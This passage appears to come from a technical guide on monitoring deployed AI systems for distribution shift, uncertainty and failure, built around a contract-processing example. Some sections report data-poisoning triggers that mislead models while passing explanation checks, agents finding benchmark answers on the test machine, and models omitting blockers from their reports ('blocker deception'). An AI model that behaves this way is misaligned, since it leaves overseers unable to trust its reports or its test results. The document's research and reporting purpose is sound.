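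Photographs have thousands of pixels, so a tester has to reduce them to a few numbers before comparing them. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of doing this on handwritten digits and small photographs. The best method overall was to run the images through the classifier already in use and compare its output probabilities, with one test per category and the permitted 5% false-alarm rate divided among the tests. Across many simulated changes, this method detected on average 19% with 10 images, 47% with 100 and 79% with 10,000. When a change affected only a tenth of the images, it detected 66% even with 10,000.

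Some of the shifts they found did no harm. One classifier learned to recognise objects photographed from one side and then received pictures taken from the other. The test detected the change, but accuracy did not fall. The test also found that the standard training and test sets of the MNIST digits differ, with the sixes in the training set leaning slightly to the right. Researchers had long treated the two sets as random samples of the same data.

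### Harmless shifts and invisible harm

A change in the inputs does not reliably indicate a change in accuracy. Suppose contracts state payment terms of 30, 60 or 90 days, and the system finds the stated term 97% of the time for each of the three.

| Situation | Share stating 30, 60 and 90 days | Correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At testing | 70%, 20%, 10% | The stated term | 97% |
| New suppliers arrive | 30%, 30%, 40% | The stated term | 97% |
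| A law caps terms at 60 days | 70%, 20%, 10% | 60 days where the contract states 90 | 87% |

A two-sample test on either the contracts or the answers would detect the new suppliers but not the law, which changes neither. The system is now wrong about every 90-day contract, but only someone who knows about the law can tell.

### Why unlabelled data cannot settle accuracy

Even when a shift is visible, its effect on accuracy depends on the cause. Suppose a model calls a patient ill whenever an X-ray shows a shadow. In testing, 16 of 20 ill patients and 8 of 80 healthy patients had a shadow, so the model classified 88 of the 100 patients correctly. Later, the share of X-rays with a shadow rises from 24% to 66%. At least three different causes could explain this rise.

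| What changed | Patients the model gets right, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| More patients have shadows, and a shadow is as likely as before to mean illness | 76 |
| More patients are ill, and an ill patient is as likely as before to have a shadow | 82 |
| A scanner fault adds shadows to 42 healthy patients' images | 46 |

The X-rays and the model's answers could be identical in all three situations. A method that gives the right accuracy for one will give the wrong accuracy for the others, and more unlabelled X-rays will not help.

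Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove the general result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even someone with perfect knowledge of the old inputs, the old correct answers and the new inputs can work out any given model's accuracy on the new inputs only if their assumptions about the change leave a single possible pattern of correct answers. If two patterns remain possible, some model is more accurate under one than under the other.

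The most common assumption is covariate shift (the first row of the table), in which the inputs change but the correct answer for each input does not. This assumption is enough to determine accuracy only if the new inputs also lie within the range of the old ones. A company that tested its system on contracts of up to 60 pages can reweight the results for a different mix of lengths, but those results do not determine accuracy at 100 pages.

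### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Garg and colleagues also propose a simple estimate that often works. The company uses labelled test cases to choose a confidence threshold, so that the share of cases below it equals the system's error rate. It then estimates the error rate on new cases as the share that fall below the same threshold. If the system was wrong on 30 of 1,000 test contracts, the company sets the threshold so that 30 of them fall below it. If 70 of the next 1,000 contracts fall below that threshold, the estimated error rate is 7%.

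The estimate is right whenever the number of confident mistakes equals the number of unconfident correct answers, even if the 30 least confident answers are not the 30 wrong ones. The method therefore assumes that this balance still holds after the change. The law on payment terms would break the balance by adding confident mistakes. Garg and colleagues give another example, in which the clearest cases disappear from the new data and the estimate is too high.

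They compared the method with several others, including one that uses the model's average confidence as the estimate of its accuracy. The table shows the average error of each method's estimates, in percentage points, after they adjusted the models' confidence on the old data.

| New data | Average confidence | Threshold method |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural changes | 6.0 | 0.8 |
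| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Online comments | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Manufactured and other non-living things, new subtypes | 29.9 | 18.3 |

If the estimate were off by one or two points, the contract company couldn't tell whether accuracy was 97% or 95%, but it could detect a fall to 87%. An estimate that is off by 11 or 18 points is too inaccurate to be useful. The largest errors occurred with subtypes missing from the training data, and the company would face a similar situation if it bought a construction firm with its own kinds of contract.

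### Training models to disagree

Another approach checks whether the training data determine the answer on a new case. Many models can fit the same training data about equally well. If all of them give the same answer on the new case, the training data probably determine it, but if some give a different answer, the data do not.

Ginsberg and colleagues built a test called Detectron on this idea:

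1. Train a new model to match the correct answers on the old data and to disagree with the original model on a small batch of new cases. The new cases have so little weight that disagreeing on all of them counts for less than getting one more old case right.
2. Set aside the new cases on which the models disagree, and train another model to disagree on the rest, up to five models in total.
3. Repeat the procedure 100 times with batches of unseen old cases in place of the new ones.
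4. Raise an alarm if the disagreement rate on the new cases is higher than in 95% of the runs on old cases.

A variant replaces the disagreement rate with entropy, a measure of how evenly the models' combined prediction is spread over the possible answers.

Detectron needs the original training data and has to train new models at every check. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called D3M that avoids both. D3M uses a model whose last layer gives a range of plausible scores for each answer instead of a single score. Drawing from that range many times produces many slightly different sets of predictions. D3M records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's main predictions, first on repeated samples of old cases and then on new ones. It raises an alarm when the new rate is unusually high compared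 with the rates on old cases.

Both papers tested detection on three datasets: heart-disease records from different hospitals, tissue images from different hospitals, and a recreated set of small photographs. The original models were less accurate on the new data in all three, so a higher detection rate is better.

| New data | Cases | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
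| Heart records | 10 | 24% | 45% | 38% |
| Heart records | 50 | 82% | 100% | 69% |
| Photographs | 10 | 37% | 35% | 40% |
| Photographs | 50 | 83% | 92% | 74% |
| Tissue images | 10 | 97% | 97% | 89% |
| Tissue images | 50 | 96% | 100% | 99% |

Detecting most harmful changes from 50 unlabelled cases is impressive, but the comparison with Detectron seems to favour D3M unfairly. Nguyen and colleagues allowed D3M a 10% false-alarm rate, while their Detectron figures are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues published for a 5% rate. The comparison also omits Detectron's entropy variant. D3M's results on the heart records varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points at 50 cases.

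There is better evidence on how D3M responds to harmless changes. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days. Its accuracy barely changed in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the new data. Accuracy fell, and D3M detected the change, but so did every method they compared it with.

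They also try to prove that a large enough rise in disagreement implies a rise in errors. They assume that the correct answers stay the same, that the models' error rate on old data is at most ε, and that the probability of any set of inputs changes by at most κ. Their proof requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε). But the inputs on which two models disagree are a set of inputs, so disagreement can rise by at most κ. If κ is 10% and ε is 3%, disagreement would have to rise by 26 points but could rise by at most 10. The evidence that rising disagreement indicates rising errors therefore comes from the experiments, not the proof.

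### Monitoring predicted errors

The company could also train a second model to predict where the first one goes wrong. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, use such a model to adapt the alarm that Podkopaev and Ramdas designed for labelled data. They use labelled cases to choose two thresholds, one for counting an error as large and one for flagging a predicted error. They choose the pair that catches as many large errors as possible while keeping false flags below a set share of all flags, such as 20%. After deployment, they apply the same alarm rule to the share of cases flagged, comparing it with the rate of large errors in the labelled data.

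The second model does not have to predict errors very accurately. Amoukou and colleagues tried the method on four sets of tabular data, including house prices and bicycle hire. They removed most of one group from the training data, such as houses above the median on some feature, and then gradually reintroduced it. The error predictors explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, but they still flagged 40% to 90% of the large errors, and usually fewer than a quarter of the flags were false. Amoukou and colleagues report that the method detected harmful shifts well and kept false alarms under control.

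The guarantee against false alarms assumes that false flags, averaged over the time in use, make up no larger a share of all cases than they did in the labelled data. Suppose 8 of the company's 1,000 labelled contracts were flagged even though the answers were correct. If a new supplier's messy but readable contracts raise that to 50 in every 1,000, they may cause a false alarm. Even when the assumption holds, the monitor can miss real problems. The new law, for example, would not change the predicted errors, so the monitor would not react to it.

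### The competence envelope

The methods so far judge a system by its inputs and answers. In August 2026, Shakhovska and colleagues argued that this is not enough, and that a check must also cover how the model reaches its answers. Their competence envelope is the set of operating conditions ω for which

*R*(ω) ≥ *r*₀ and *F*(ω) ≥ *f*₀,

where *R* is the reliability of the predictions and *F* is how faithfully the explanations reflect the model's computation. The conditions vary along four kinds of stress.

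| Stress | Example from the experiments | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Reddit posts from 2023 instead of 2019 | Sets of answers meant to include the right one 90% of the time do so 85% of the time, down from 94% |
| Scarcity | 300 training messages instead of 4,000 | Explanation distance rises from 0.13 to 0.33 |
| Contamination | An attacker plants a rare phrase in training messages | The phrase misleads the model 88% of the time, up from 28% |
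| Loss of resources | Removing the smallest 70% of the model's weights to save computing power | Explanation distance rises to 0.26 |

To compute the explanation distance, the researchers list how strongly the model relies on each feature and compare the list with a reference. The distance is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists, and they set its limit at 0.20. They report that drift mainly harms predictions and scarcity mainly harms explanations, so neither check can replace the other. This result follows partly from how they took the measurements. In the Telegram experiment, the explanation distance depends on the trained model and not on the incoming messages, so it is the same every month for each training size and could not have detected drift.

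### A theorem built on a hidden feature

The paper's main theorem is that two models can match on every check based on inputs, correct answers and predictions, yet differ by a chosen amount in both their explanations and their accuracy after release. The proof constructs such a pair by adding a feature that is zero in all the test data, then giving it no weight in one model and a large weight in the other. The models make identical predictions until the feature becomes active in use. In a numerical demonstration, both models were right 82% of the time in testing, but activating the feature cut the accuracy of the model with the large weight to 41%.

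The hidden feature works like the secret trigger in a backdoor attack. The result is correct, but close to the familiar point that testing can't reveal what a model does on untested kinds of input. A second theorem extends the result to features that are almost absent from the test data.

Shakhovska and colleagues call the pair an "existence witness" and do not claim that deployed models typically contain such a feature. The theorem also covers only what a tester can certify before the change. Shakhovska and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover monitors that compare live inputs with test inputs. Such a monitor could detect the feature as soon as it became active.

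The theorem also doesn't guarantee that checking explanations will find the problem. When the researchers planted the phrase in the Telegram training data, the explanation distance rose from 0.10 to 0.18, still below their limit of 0.20, so the model would have passed. They also planted a phrase in the training data of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. When 20% of one category's messages contained the phrase, it misled the model 99% of the time. The explanation check missed this too, because the researchers ran it only on messages without the phrase.

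### The monitor's results

The paper also reports that a monitor using only unlabelled data "anticipates deployment error up to six years ahead", with a rank correlation of 0.90 on the Reddit posts. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the years fall in the same order whether ranked by monitor reading or by error rate. But the correlation uses five yearly points, from 2019 to 2023, and compares each year's monitor reading with that year's error rate, so it does not test whether the monitor can predict error in later years.

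A random ordering of five years would give a correlation of 0.90 or more about 4% of the time. Errors also rose every year, so any measure that did the same, including the date itself, would have had a correlation of 1. On the Telegram messages, the correlation was 0.60 over five months, and the monitor reading fell slightly after March while the error rate rose from 28% to 35%.

The text describes the monitor as combining three signals, but the results table describes only one, the average of one minus the model's highest probability. This average-confidence method did worse than the threshold method in Garg and colleagues' comparison. Read as an error rate, its value for Reddit was 24% in 2019 (the true rate was 15%) and 27% in 2023 (the true rate was 34.5%).

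The other headline result, a 28% reduction in error from declining to answer the riskiest cases, matches the Reddit data when the system declines half of all posts. The error rate then falls from 32.4% to 23.4%. Declining 30% of posts lowers it to 26.9%. The score therefore helps rank cases by risk, but the remaining answers are still far too unreliable for a use that requires 95% accuracy.

### Applying these methods to language models

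Most of these experiments used images or tables of data, and some of the methods need access that a customer renting a language model may not have.

| Method | What it needs in use | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sample tests in *Failing Loudly* | Inputs or output probabilities | Images |
| Confidence threshold | Output probabilities | Images, reviews and comments |
| Detectron | Training data and the ability to train new models | Images and tables |
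| D3M | A specially built last layer | Images and tables |
| Predicted errors | A second model trained on known errors | Tables |
| Competence monitor | Output probabilities | Social-media posts |

Garg and colleagues' text classifiers were versions of DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019. Shakhovska and colleagues also measured drift in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose accuracy on the Telegram task fell from 70% to 59% in five months, but they used labels to measure the decline, so this result does not test the monitor. In all these experiments, the system chose from fixed categories or predicted a number, so none of them tested a model writing free text.

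"In distribution" is hard to define for a general language model. Its training data cover so many subjects that few contracts are clearly outside them, and customers usually can't inspect the data. Similar wording is weak evidence of similar difficulty, since adding "not" to a payment clause barely changes the text but reverses its meaning. Disagreement between answers is also harder to count, because "30 days" and "one month" may or may not mean the same thing.

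The company can avoid some of these problems by using its own test contracts as the reference instead of the model's training data. It can run two-sample tests on the features that predicted errors on those contracts, such as length or the kind of clause. It can also train a simple classifier to tell this month's contracts from the tested ones, a technique from *Failing Loudly*. A paralegal would then read the contracts that the classifier scores as most likely to be new. Reading twenty of these would probably reveal trouble with a new supplier sooner than reading twenty random ones, but their error rate would not be the system's overall error rate.

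## Whether a system can recognise the cases it will get wrong

A monitor can show that the contract system is making more errors this month, but a clerk with one contract needs to know whether to trust the system's answer for that contract. If the system could recognise the contracts it is likely to get wrong, it could pass those to the paralegal and answer the rest. This is called selective prediction. The system gives each answer a confidence score and abstains if the score is below a threshold.

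Selective prediction can send far fewer cases to human review than a limit on length alone. The system is right on 80% of long contracts, so the 60-page limit sends all of them to the paralegal. But suppose that, of every 80 long contracts, 50 are straightforward and the system is right on 98% of them, while the other 30 are difficult and it is right on half. If the confidence score separates the two kinds, the system can process the 50 with about one error, and the paralegal reads only the other 30.

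### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out where to put the threshold in 1957, for machines that read printed characters. Let *q* be the probability that an answer is right, *L* the loss from a mistake and *r* the cost of a human review. Accepting the answer costs (1 − *q*)*L* on average, so the system should answer only when

*q* ≥ 1 − *r*/*L*.

If a mistake costs ten times as much as a review, the system should send a reviewer any case it has less than a 90% chance of getting right. At the contract company, a wrong term costs $400 and a review costs $20, so the threshold is 95%. The company used the same calculation to set its required level, but Chow's rule applies it to each contract separately.

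Raising the threshold lowers coverage (the share of cases the system answers) and should also lower the error rate among those answers. The table shows hypothetical results for 1,000 contracts. The costs include $20 for each contract sent to review.

| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Wrong answers | Total cost at $200 a mistake | Total cost at $400 a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 3 of 500 (0.6%) | $10,600 | $11,200 |
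| 95% | 75% | 11 of 750 (1.5%) | $7,200 | $9,400 |
| 90% | 85% | 18 of 850 (2.1%) | $6,600 | $10,200 |
| 70% | 95% | 38 of 950 (4.0%) | $8,600 | $16,200 |
| None | 100% | 60 of 1,000 (6.0%) | $12,000 | $24,000 |

Plotting the error rate against coverage gives a risk–coverage curve. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the curve would be flat at 6%, and abstaining would create work without lowering the error rate.

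The cheapest threshold is 90% when a mistake costs $200 and 95% when it costs $400, as Chow's rule predicts. A 70% threshold would cost more, though it would also satisfy the finance department because 96% of the answers would be right. It lets through 100 contracts that a 90% threshold would stop, and 20 of those are wrong. Reviewing all 100 would cost less than the 20 mistakes.

Chow's rule needs a true probability, and a system's "95%" may be nothing of the kind.

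### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, gives a guarantee even when the system's probabilities are wrong. It produces a set of possible answers that should include the correct one at a chosen rate. For a rate of 95%, the contract company would take these steps:

1. Collect 199 contracts with known payment terms that played no part in building the system.
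2. Give each a strangeness score, again one minus the probability of the correct term.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 190th as the cutoff. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For each new contract, keep every term that would score 0.85 or less, which means every term with a probability of at least 15%.

If the system gives 97% to "30 days" and 2% to "60 days", the set contains only "30 days", and the company can use that answer. If the system gives them 55% and 40%, the set contains both, and the contract goes to the paralegal.

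The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new contract comes from the same source as the other 199, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined order. It is therefore in the first 190 places 95% of the time, and in those cases the set includes the correct term. With *n* known cases and a permitted error rate α, the cutoff is the score whose place in the order is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number. The guarantee also holds for a poor system, but its sets are larger and it passes on more cases.

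The 95% is an average over all contracts. If nine in ten contracts are short, the sets could include the correct term for 98% of short contracts but only 68% of long ones and still average 95% (0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68%). The company could fix this by calculating a separate cutoff for long contracts, which would require at least 19 long contracts with known terms, and preferably many more.

The 95% guarantee is an average over all contracts, including those the system does not answer. Suppose the system answers only when a set contains a single term, which is true of 800 of 1,000 sets, and all 50 sets that miss the correct term are among those 800. The system would then be wrong on 6.25% of the contracts it answers, although the guarantee holds.

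The ranking argument fails under distribution shift because a new contract is no longer equally likely to take any place in the order. If a new law caps payment terms at 60 days, the system will still give high probability to "90 days" wherever a contract states it, and the set will contain only that wrong answer. Shakhovska and colleagues' Telegram sets fell short of their 90% target as the news changed. Reweighting the known cases can restore the guarantee if only the mix of contracts has changed and the company knows how it has changed.

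### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be right on average and still be useless for identifying which cases a system will get wrong. Suppose two systems each get 95 of 100 contracts right.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the 95 right answers | 95% | 80% |
| Confidence on the 5 wrong answers | 95% | 70% |
| Calibration | Perfect | Poor |
| Discrimination | None | Perfect |

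System A's stated confidence matches its accuracy exactly, but no confidence threshold can separate its five mistakes from its correct answers. System B's stated confidence is too low on the answers it gets right, but a threshold of 75% flags every mistake.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. It is 0.5 for System A, counting ties as half, and 1 for System B. Most real scores are in between. If 5% of answers are wrong, and confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, then setting aside the least confident fifth of cases catches about half the mistakes at an AUROC of 0.75 and about a quarter at 0.54. Setting aside a fifth of cases at random would catch about a fifth of the mistakes.

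With enough labelled cases, a company can repair calibration by replacing each stated confidence with the success rate it has observed at that level. This leaves the cases in the same order, so it does not improve discrimination, which would require new information about each case.

### The agent-reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues measured both properties, and ten others, in a study of AI agents published in February 2026 and later revised. The revised version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, and uses two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, calculation and reading files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

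Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They chose this method because it is the only one available to people who use these models through standard interfaces.

| Dimension | Measure | Score (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the success rate over repeated runs of a task |
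| | Choice of actions | Similarity between runs in how often the agent takes each type of action |
| | Order of actions | Similarity between runs in the sequence of actions |
| | Resources | Falls as cost, time and number of calls vary more between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy with changed formats and names, divided by normal accuracy |
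| | Wording | Accuracy on reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and accuracy |
| | Discrimination | AUROC |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², with success as 1 and failure as 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, in tasks with a violation |

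The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score as the measure of predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

In the study, agents' accuracy rose steadily over two years while their reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well but were more sensitive to reworded instructions.

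In the current scores on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. This is partly because robustness had little room to improve, with 12 of the 15 agents scoring above 0.9. Consistency had more room, as no agent scored above 0.84. The newest models listed are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

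The revision also corrected two problems. The original formula for outcome consistency gave a task a score of zero unless all its runs agreed, a mistake that four readers independently pointed out. Agents had also been able to find GAIA's answers in a file on the test computer and on websites that copy the benchmark. The researchers blocked access to these sources, and the general trend remained.

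### Better calibration without better discrimination

Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. The GAIA scores on Princeton University's *Benchmark* page show how much calibration and discrimination can differ.

| Agents on GAIA | Accuracy | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
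| Average of the five least accurate | 25.5% | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Average of the five most accurate | 72.0% | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.5 (one of the five most accurate) | 62.8% | 0.88 | 0.76 |

The most accurate agents are right nearly three times as often as the least accurate, but their confidence doesn't predict their mistakes any better.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that training after the initial stage has reduced overconfidence. Some of the improvement in calibration could also come from higher accuracy. An agent that always reported 95% confidence, without assessing anything, would score about 0.31 for calibration if it were right 25.5% of the time and 0.77 if it were right 72% of the time. At GPT-5.5's accuracy, the same agent would score only 0.68, so GPT-5.5's score of 0.88 must reflect more realistic confidence.

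The results for the most accurate agent on the tracker are less encouraging. Across both benchmarks, it averages 80.0% accuracy, 0.80 calibration and 0.54 discrimination. An equally accurate agent that always claimed 100% confidence would score almost the same.

Rabanser and colleagues also drew accuracy–coverage curves to see whether abstaining would help. On GAIA, most agents became modestly more accurate when they dropped their least confident answers. On τ-bench, most agents did about as well as if they had abstained at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. These curves are imprecise because an agent that is right 80% of the time fails only about five of the 26 tasks. Grading errors had also distorted the confidence results. Calibration improved when the researchers removed the faulty tasks, since an agent that confidently gives a correct answer looks overconfident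 if the answer key is wrong.

### Predicting success before starting

A confidence estimate is most useful before an agent starts, when the user can still give the task to someone else. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested such estimates by asking Claude, Llama and GPT models for their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before they tried them. Every model overestimated its success. The overestimate shrank in successive Claude models, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

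Newer models are still overconfident on longer tasks. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models read a description of a command-line task and estimated their chance of success before acting. GLM-5.2, the best calibrated, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on the easier benchmark and 15 on the harder one. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, overestimated by 38 and 41 points. All the models lowered their estimates for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

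In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared predictions made before, during and after 100 difficult programming tasks. For each model, one copy wrote the code and another estimated the chance of success. The second copy could read files but not run tests.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted after seeing the code | AUROC before starting | AUROC after seeing the code |
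|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished code did not help any of the models tell successes from failures, and may have made them worse at it. All three differences were in that direction, but they were too small to be statistically significant with 100 tasks. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer.

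Claude's confidence estimates during the work were no more informative. Its average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points). A rule that stopped work when confidence dropped would have stopped many attempts that went on to succeed.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence but roughly doubled the cost per task. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug search lowered confidence equally for good and bad code. Simple recalibration worked better, cutting the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.42 to 0.01, while the bug search cut it to 0.30. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more for bad code, which suggests the search found real problems, though this evidence is again weak.

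An agent's confidence may also distinguish hard tasks from easy ones without predicting which attempts will fail. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested this on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in simulated household tasks. In the first few steps, the model's confidence separated easy tasks from hard ones with an AUROC of 0.83. Across repeated attempts at the same task, its confidence at the first step separated successes from failures with an AUROC of only 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Over all steps this rose to 0.65, but counting the steps taken so far gave 0.75, probably because failing attempts run longer.

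### Abstaining on unanswerable questions

Some questions can't be answered from the information available, such as what a contract's payment term is when the schedule that states it was never scanned. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested whether language models decline such questions and found that even the best often did not. Larger models had little advantage. GPT-4o and o1 ranked near the top, but not far above Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

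Extra training in reasoning made models more accurate on answerable questions but worse at abstaining. More accurate models were better at declining mathematics problems with missing information, but worse at declining questions about events after their training data ended. A carefully written system prompt helped models abstain. These models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

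A model may contain the information it needs to abstain and still answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often fail to say that a problem is unsolvable. Scoring could be one cause. If training gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, guessing never lowers the score, so by Chow's rule the best confidence threshold for answering is zero.

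### Obstacles that agents do not report

An agent can also find clear evidence that it cannot finish a task and omit that evidence from its report. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception".

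OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. A company that builds its own system on the same models does not automatically get those instructions, so it would have to write and test its own. The company can also use software to detect failures without relying on the agent's account. If the contract system tries to open Schedule B and the file is missing, the software can record the failed attempt and send the contract to the paralegal, whatever confidence the system reports.

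## What to do when a limit is reached

Handing the contract with the missing schedule to the paralegal is only one response to a limit. Some responses keep the system working on part of the job, while others stop the work altogether.

| Response | In the contract example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | The system marks the term in a 58-page contract as doubtful | Clerks may learn to ignore the mark |
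| Narrow the task | The system accepts contracts only up to 40 pages | The paralegal reads more contracts |
| Switch to a simpler system | The company pays the invoice at once, whatever the term | About $49 in interest on $10,000 paid 30 days early, at 6% a year |
| Hand over to a person | The paralegal finds the term | $20 and a delay |
| Stop | Nobody pays the invoice until someone resolves the problem | The supplier may get paid late |

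Stopping the system is the most drastic response but not always the safest. A system that stops paying invoices can hurt a small supplier, and a car that stops in a junction can block an ambulance. The company therefore has to decide in advance how to respond and who can order each response.

### Thresholds for warning, suspending and resuming

The company's CUSUM chart adds 1.2 to a running total for each error and subtracts 0.075 for each correct answer. If the company suspends the system when the total reaches 6.9, it can set a warning at 4.6 to give itself time to prepare. It also needs a separate rule for putting the system back into service.

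Without that rule, the system could switch on and off repeatedly. Suppose an error raises the total to 7.0 and suspends the system. Two correct answers lower the total to 6.85, which returns the system to service, and the next error suspends it again. Engineers prevent this by making the condition for resuming stricter than the condition for suspension, a technique called hysteresis. Many thermostats use it, for example by turning the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C.

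| State | Begins when | What the paralegal does | Ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | The system passes its tests | Checks 30 of the week's 200 short contracts | The total reaches 4.6 |
| Warning | The total reaches 4.6 | Checks 100 a week | The total returns to 0 or reaches 6.9 |
| Suspended | The total reaches 6.9 | Reads all 200 and supplies the terms | The system makes at most five errors in a week's 200 contracts |

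If the error rate has really risen to 10%, the total takes about 43 more checked contracts to go from 4.6 to 6.9. Checking that many takes two working days at the higher rate of checking, instead of seven at the normal rate. At the usual 3% error rate, a false warning occurs about once in 4,000 checked contracts, or every two and a half years. Each one lasts about a week and costs roughly $1,400 in extra checking.

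During a suspension, the system keeps answering in the background so that the company can compare its answers with the paralegal's. To show 95% accuracy with 90% confidence, the system can make at most five errors in 200 answers. A repaired system with a 3% error rate has a 44% chance of passing in any week, so it takes a little over two weeks on average to pass. A system with a 6% error rate passes about one week in 56.

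Keeping a good system suspended costs the company $1,600 a week, because the paralegal costs $20 and the system's errors cost $12 per contract. Leaving a system with a 10% error rate in service costs $4,000 a week more than using the paralegal. If the company finds and repairs a specific fault, it can test the system on stored contracts and put it back in service sooner.

### Runtime assurance and the minimal risk condition

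Runtime assurance lets a complex controller, such as a neural network, run a machine for as long as a simpler controller could still take over safely. Engineers have used a version called the Simplex architecture since the 1990s. They check the simple controller thoroughly and add a monitor, which repeatedly calculates whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe if the complex one ran a moment longer. If not, the monitor switches control to the simple controller.

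Suppose a car's simple controller can only brake. At speed *v*, with a switching delay τ and a deceleration *a*, the car needs a distance of

*d* = *v*τ + *v*² / (2*a*)

to stop. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 5 m/s², that is 10 + 40 = 50 metres. The monitor has to switch before the clear road ahead falls below 50 metres, even if the complex controller seems to be driving well. In fog, with 40 metres of visibility, the same formula limits the car to about 64 km/h.

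The complex controller can make any mistake without making the car unsafe, as long as the monitor, the brakes and the distance measurement all work. If the distance measurement comes from the same neural network that is driving, one error can cause both the controller and its monitor to fail.

In automated driving, the fallback is to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when the vehicle can't or shouldn't finish its trip. The best stop depends on what still works. A car with a failing sensor might reach a car park, while one that has lost its steering may have to brake in its lane with its hazard lights on. Stopping in a lane is still dangerous on a busy motorway, so "minimal risk" means the least risk available at the time.

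### Splitting and restarting long agent tasks

A language-model agent can sometimes finish a task beyond its limit by splitting it into pieces. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 300-step task in about 5% of attempts, so one success takes about 20 attempts, or 6,100 steps. If the agent instead saves a checkpoint after every 30 correct steps and repeats only the pieces that fail, it needs about 410 steps on average.

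This saving depends on a check that catches every bad piece. If the check misses one bad piece in five, all ten accepted pieces are right only 51% of the time. Repeating a piece also doesn't help if the agent fails it every time.

Splitting a task can help even without repetition. In Zhao's arithmetic experiment, a small model got 24 steps right in 87% of runs when they were the whole problem, but in only 72% when they were the first half of a 48-step problem. If the second half is no harder than the first, two separate runs would both succeed about 76% of the time, while at most 72% of the long runs could have been right throughout.

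Starting a new conversation can avoid the loss of accuracy that OpenAI's Codex team found in long, repeatedly summarised conversations. But it also discards useful information, as the Claude Code bug did when it deleted the model's earlier reasoning.

A checkpoint should record the goal, the decisions made and the reasons for them, and the work still to do. Software, rather than the agent, should supply facts such as which files have changed, because notes that an agent writes when it is already in trouble may repeat its errors. In Song and Cai's puzzles, the agent's own record of the situation usually went wrong before its actions did.

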